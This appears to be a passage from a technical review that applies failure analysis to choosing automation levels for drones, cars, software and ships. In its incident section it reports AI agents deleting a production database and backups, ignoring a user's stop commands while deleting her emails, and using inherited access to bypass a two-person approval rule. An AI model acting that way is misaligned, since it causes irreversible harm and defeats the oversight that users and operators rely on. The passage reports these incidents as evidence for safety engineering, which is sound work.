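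JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drones. SORA starts from the consequences of losing control. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below, and the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two ratings determine which of six assurance levels, SAIL I to VI, applies. Under version 2.5, SAIL I allows a loss of control about once in ten flight hours, and each higher level reduces the permitted rate by a factor of ten.

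A drone 3 m across that flies at up to 35 m/s, where it is unlikely to meet other aircraft, needs SAIL III over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, which means fewer than one loss of control in 1,000 hours. Over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone needs SAIL V, which means fewer than one in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight alone would take 3,000 hours without a loss of control over farmland and 300,000 hours over the town.

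| Scale | What it grades | Treatment of failure |
|---|---|---|
| ALFUS | Mission, environment and independence from people | Indirect, through the need for help |
| Surgical levels | Who makes the decisions | None |
| SAE levels | Who drives and who performs the fallback | Who responds |
| IEEE proposal | Behaviour after a stop, fault or power loss | What the robot does |
| SORA | Assurance needed for a particular flight | How rarely control may fail |

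SORA's levels are a poor guide to how work is divided between pilot and drone, since a remote pilot might steer one SAIL V flight by hand and only monitor another. SORA also assigns levels to operations rather than drones, so the same aircraft can need different levels on the same day. A parachute can lower the ground-risk rating only if the operator can show that it works, including after the failure that makes it necessary. If the drone's main battery also powers the parachute's release, a dead battery would disable both the drone and the parachute.

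## Choosing an automation level from a failure analysis

Under SORA, the operator decides how much of the flying a person does. The maker of the motorway pilot similarly chooses whether an attentive driver, a user who takes over on request, or the car itself responds when the radar fails. A failure analysis can inform that choice, because the response largely determines how many failures become dangerous.

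### A procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of the methods described so far, not a published standard. For each failure mode, engineers answer five questions:

1. How often does it occur?
2. How often does the system detect it?
3. Who or what can respond at each candidate level?
4. Is there enough time for that response?
5. What rate of hazardous events remains?

They then add up the remaining rates and allow a level only if the total is within a target that they set beforehand.

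A person may have time to react without having time to understand the situation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) looks for failure modes in each exchange between a person and a machine. In its invented example, software recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may ignore it or follow it blindly. For the motorway pilot, a takeover therefore counts as a success only if the user ends up driving safely.

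If undetected failures are always hazardous, the remaining rate for one failure mode is

h = λ[(1 − d) + d(1 − r)],

where λ is the failure rate, d is the detection coverage and r is the chance that the fallback succeeds. The first term in the brackets covers failures that nobody detects, and the second covers detected failures that the fallback mishandles. The expression simplifies to h = λ(1 − dr).

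The table uses illustrative values for the radar, with λ = 0.0001 per hour. The figures in brackets are hazardous events per year in a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven an hour a day.

| Detection coverage | User takes over (r = 0.95) | Car stops by itself (r = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (22) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (4) |
| 99.99% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (18) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (0.4) |

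Better detection prevents between three and four events a year with either fallback. That is 90% of the events when the car stops by itself but only 16% when the user takes over, so better detection matters mainly once the fallback is reliable. A manufacturer that relies on the user would gain far more by switching to a car that stops by itself, which prevents about 18 events a year even at 99% detection.

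The accuracy of these results depends on the inputs. For example, a run of 200 successful tests of the automatic stop would support only an r of about 0.985. With that r and 99% detection, the rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than twice the figure in the table.

The formula also underestimates the safety of Level 2, where the driver may notice a failure that the pilot misses. Suppose Level 2 drivers handle 80% of undetected failures and 95% of detected ones. The Level 2 version is then safer than the Level 4 version whenever detection coverage is below about 94%. If drivers handle only half of the undetected failures, that threshold falls to 91%. A manufacturer whose car is poor at detecting its own failures should therefore keep the driver watching, even if the car's automatic stop is excellent.

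### One level for every failure mode

The best response to one failure mode may be a poor response to another. The next table adds two failure modes to the radar failure, again with illustrative values. If the main computer stops, the user has little time to react, but the car has a backup computer. The user usually has plenty of time to react when the car approaches roadworks, but the car may stop in a dangerous place if it cannot follow a temporary lane layout.

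| Failure mode | Rate per hour | Detected | User succeeds | Car succeeds | Hazard with user | Hazard with car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar fails | 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 95% | 99.9% | 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Main computer stops | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 80% | 99% | 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pilot cannot follow roadworks | 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 99% | 70% | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.70 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | | | 9.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.91 × 10⁻⁶ |

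If the target is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, neither version passes. A design that calls on the user only for roadworks and handles the other failures itself would pass, at 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This design is SAE Level 3 because it relies on the user for one kind of failure, but it is safer than the Level 4 version.

The manufacturer could also exclude roadworks from the ODD and have the car leave the motorway before it reaches them. If this works whenever the pilot recognises roadworks in advance, the total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the pilot remains Level 4. Almost half of that total comes from roadworks that the pilot does not recognise, and excluding roadworks from the ODD does not reduce that contribution.

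### Failures that are not independent

The calculations above assume that a radar failure does not affect the fallback. Suppose that 5% of radar failures share a cause with a camera failure, as in the earlier example, and that the automatic stop needs the camera. The chance that the stop succeeds falls from 99.9% to about 94.9%, and the hazard rate at 99% detection rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The automatic fallback is then no more likely to succeed than the user was assumed to be. The user's chance of success would also fall, since the car needs the camera to keep its distance during the takeover.

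Engineers who test the stop by disconnecting only the radar would measure 99.9% and might choose the wrong level. Adding up the rows can also mislead. A power fault that disables both the radar and the main computer appears in two rows, so the total counts it twice, and each row is calculated as if the other part still worked. Giving the power fault its own row, with its own rate and chance of recovery, is better. Ferreira and Fallahi likewise warn that their method of combining sensors does not account for shared causes, which engineers have to model separately.

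### A Bayesian model of automation risk

A more general formula comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

Here P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. In the radar example, P(H | F, A) corresponds to 1 − dr. At 99% detection, this is 5.95% with the user as the fallback and 1.1% with the automatic stop. Unlike a count of hazardous events, the formula also accounts for severity.

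Srivastava and Sah set A, which ranges from 0 to 1, to the highest of three scores because a single weakness can let a failure through. The first score is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves the system's choice, and 1 if the system decides alone. The other two measure how hard the system is to override and how long it takes to detect a failure.

This definition fits the motorway pilot badly. The Level 4 version decides alone, so it scores 1 no matter how quickly it detects failures or how reliably it stops. In the model, automation mainly means a lack of human checks, but an automatic fallback is also a check. Engineers can still use the formula, but they have to estimate P(H | F, A) for each design instead of deriving it from A.

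In a worked example, a bank's software assesses 1,000 loan applications a month. It fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With A at 0.9, 85% of failures cause harm and the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. With A at 0.1, human reviewers catch 85% of failures and the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, they are worth paying for. But Srivastava and Sah chose the 85% figures for illustration, so the example illustrates the formula but is not evidence that reviewers would catch that many failures.

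Their case study is less convincing. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing software that reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and calculate that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. This treats one actual loss as if it were an average, but a single loss does not show that failure was almost certain.

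The case study then compares two remedies. Stronger oversight would cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Srivastava and Sah nevertheless conclude that the firm should have moved spending from accuracy to oversight. By their own figures, better testing would reduce the loss more, but choosing between the remedies also requires knowing what each would cost, which the case study does not report.

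The model also assumes that the automation level does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may have been untrue at Knight Capital, where high automation may have discouraged testing. The assumption is doubtful for cars too, since a Level 4 version may contain more parts and drive in places where a Level 2 driver would switch it off. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work, which they say would need more than 500 incidents and data on how many systems were in use.

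### Who sets the target

Srivastava and Sah choose the automation level that minimises the combined cost of automation, oversight and expected harm. Under this rule, a company that saves enough money by removing oversight can justify causing more harm. Ferreira and Fallahi instead reject any design that fails the safety requirement, however much money it saves. Their rule seems better when the people at risk do not share in the savings, and the procedure above follows it.

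A gate needs a numerical threshold, which failure-rate calculations alone cannot supply. All the totals above are more than 200 times the ASIL D hardware limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but an official who compared them with human drivers might reach a different verdict. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in a workshop report in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, note that the threshold depends on how much risk the decision-makers tolerate. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) makes a similar point about space missions, whose operators can accept different levels of failure risk.

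The workshop participants also asked whether the acceptable risk should change with the level of autonomy. People tend to accept more risk when they feel in control, which supports a stricter risk target when the occupant is not driving. This argument hardly applies to people outside the car, who have no control at any level of autonomy.

A total also may not show who bears the risk. In the table of three failure modes, moving from the user to the automatic fallback cuts the total by 46% but more than triples the hazard at roadworks. Much of that extra risk would fall on road workers, who gain nothing from the pilot. A separate limit for each group at risk would prevent this, but someone would still have to set the limits.

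### Autonomy bounded by a fallback

Designers can also limit a system's authority to situations from which a verified fallback can recover. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) applies this idea to software that AI rewrites, such as the code that decides which data a computer keeps in fast memory. Tan distinguishes making a decision from having the authority to change how the system makes it. A neural network that chooses which data to keep has no autonomy in this sense if only engineers can revise it.

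Tan calls a system "AI-native" if it meets four conditions:

- An AI rewrites the code, and a detector triggers a rewrite when ordinary tuning no longer works.
- The AI chooses what makes each decision, such as a fixed rule or a learned model.
- Every revision passes a verification procedure, and a verified non-AI version remains available.
- People keep control of the system's purpose, objective and rules for correctness.

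Tan compares the fallback version to a car's minimal risk condition. With a verified fallback, the system's worst case should be no worse than the fallback's, but only if the system can switch back within a limited time and without corrupting its data.

In the formula above, this guarantee requires d and r to be almost 1. That is plausible for computer memory, where a bad choice usually causes a short delay and the system can recover. It is much less plausible for the motorway pilot, which may have two seconds to detect a frozen radar before a collision becomes unavoidable. Tan considers detection the hardest part and lists it as an open problem.

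The most useful idea for cars may be Tan's requirement that a system's grade be supported by evidence that others can audit. For rewritten code, that evidence includes the change, its test record, the reason for it and the retained fallback. SAE levels, by contrast, depend on the manufacturer's stated design intent. A certificate for the motorway pilot could list the failure rate, detection coverage and fallback success for each failure mode, along with the tests behind them, so that a regulator could check the calculation instead of relying on the stated level.

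### Incidents at low and high autonomy

Lowering the automation level of a design that misses its target may not be the cautious choice. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, among which they counted chatbots, coding tools and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 incidents autonomy was low, meaning a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242 the agent took the lead. The researchers identified 12 failure modes, such as exceeding the task or not responding to a stop command, and found all 12 at both levels.

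The counts do not show which level is safer, because nobody knows how often people used each kind of system. If people used low-autonomy systems ten times as often, high-autonomy systems would have had about five times as many incidents per use, despite their lower count. Most high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so changes in products or press coverage could explain some of the differences. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from these differences.

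The search also missed some incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes.

Individual cases are more useful for choosing a level, because they show when a person cannot serve as a fallback. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent kept deleting a user's emails while she sent stop commands from her phone, and it had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes. In such cases r is close to zero, however skilled the person is.

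Low autonomy did not guarantee a useful check either. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an outside academic noticed after publication. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure but does not necessarily prevent it.

They coded only two levels of autonomy, which hides differences that matter for r. Approving a plan in advance and seeing only a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although only the first lets the user prevent the action. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the same model on the same task while varying how humans are involved. Engineers could do this with the motorway pilot by injecting the same radar failure into its Level 2, 3 and 4 versions and comparing how often the drive ends safely.

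### Changing level during operation

A level chosen at the design stage has to suit both a fully working car and one whose radar has failed. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposed that the car instead narrow its ODD while driving, to match what its remaining working parts can do. The motorway pilot might continue without radar, but only in dry weather and below 80 km/h. Colwell built a proof of concept at the University of Waterloo.

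Whether a car should keep driving after a failure depends on how risky it is to stop. Suppose the radar has failed, the camera fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and losing both is hazardous. Driving 8 km to the next exit at 80 km/h takes six minutes and carries a 10⁻⁵ risk of losing the camera too. If a car that stops on the hard shoulder has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of being hit, driving to the exit is safer. Stopping becomes safer if the exit is more than about 16 km away. If whatever damaged the radar makes the camera ten times as likely to fail, that distance falls to about 2 km.

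*ReSonAte* (2021) describes software that estimates the current hazard rate from a system's monitors in about 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the time the monitors need. But the estimate reflects only what the monitors report. If the radar freezes and no monitor detects it, the calculated risk stays low and the car keeps its full ODD. Runtime adaptation can therefore improve the response to detected failures, but it doesn't make undetected ones less dangerous. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) adds that the outputs of machine-learning components are uncertain, which makes a risk estimate based on them harder to trust.

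Narrowing the ODD is also safer than handing work back to a person. The car can slow down without anyone's help, but it can move from Level 4 to Level 3 only if the occupant is awake and ready. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (2021) proposes reducing the automation's share of control as driving risk rises, with the driver supplying the rest. This limits the effect of faulty automation, but the driver has to do the most when the situation is dangerous. Control could also pass back and forth between the driver and the system if the estimated risk hovers around a threshold. Requiring a clear drop in risk before the system regains control would reduce this switching.

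A remote driver alone is not a sufficient fallback, because the data link can fail. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote driver. If the link fails there, the car's own system may be unable to stop safely in a place it was not designed for. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that the car never enters a place from which it could not recover alone. This restriction may also rule out some of the roadworks where operators most want remote help.

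Changing the automation level is easier on ships, where there is often more time to respond. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues point out that a 40-day voyage from China to Europe may need different levels for different phases and tasks, such as navigation, cargo and fire safety. They describe a scale based on how long the operator can be away. Its top two grades are "autonomous control", in which the system alerts an absent operator early enough to take over safely, and "full autonomy", in which no operator is needed.

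Four companies agreed in June 2026 to study a ship's bridge that would be unmanned only in low-risk conditions such as the open ocean, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a draft code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that also ties autonomous operation to set conditions. Under the draft, a function that leaves its design domain puts the ship in a degraded state, and a ship that exceeds its overall limits should enter a predefined fallback state. The IMO now has a non-mandatory code and expects to adopt a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.
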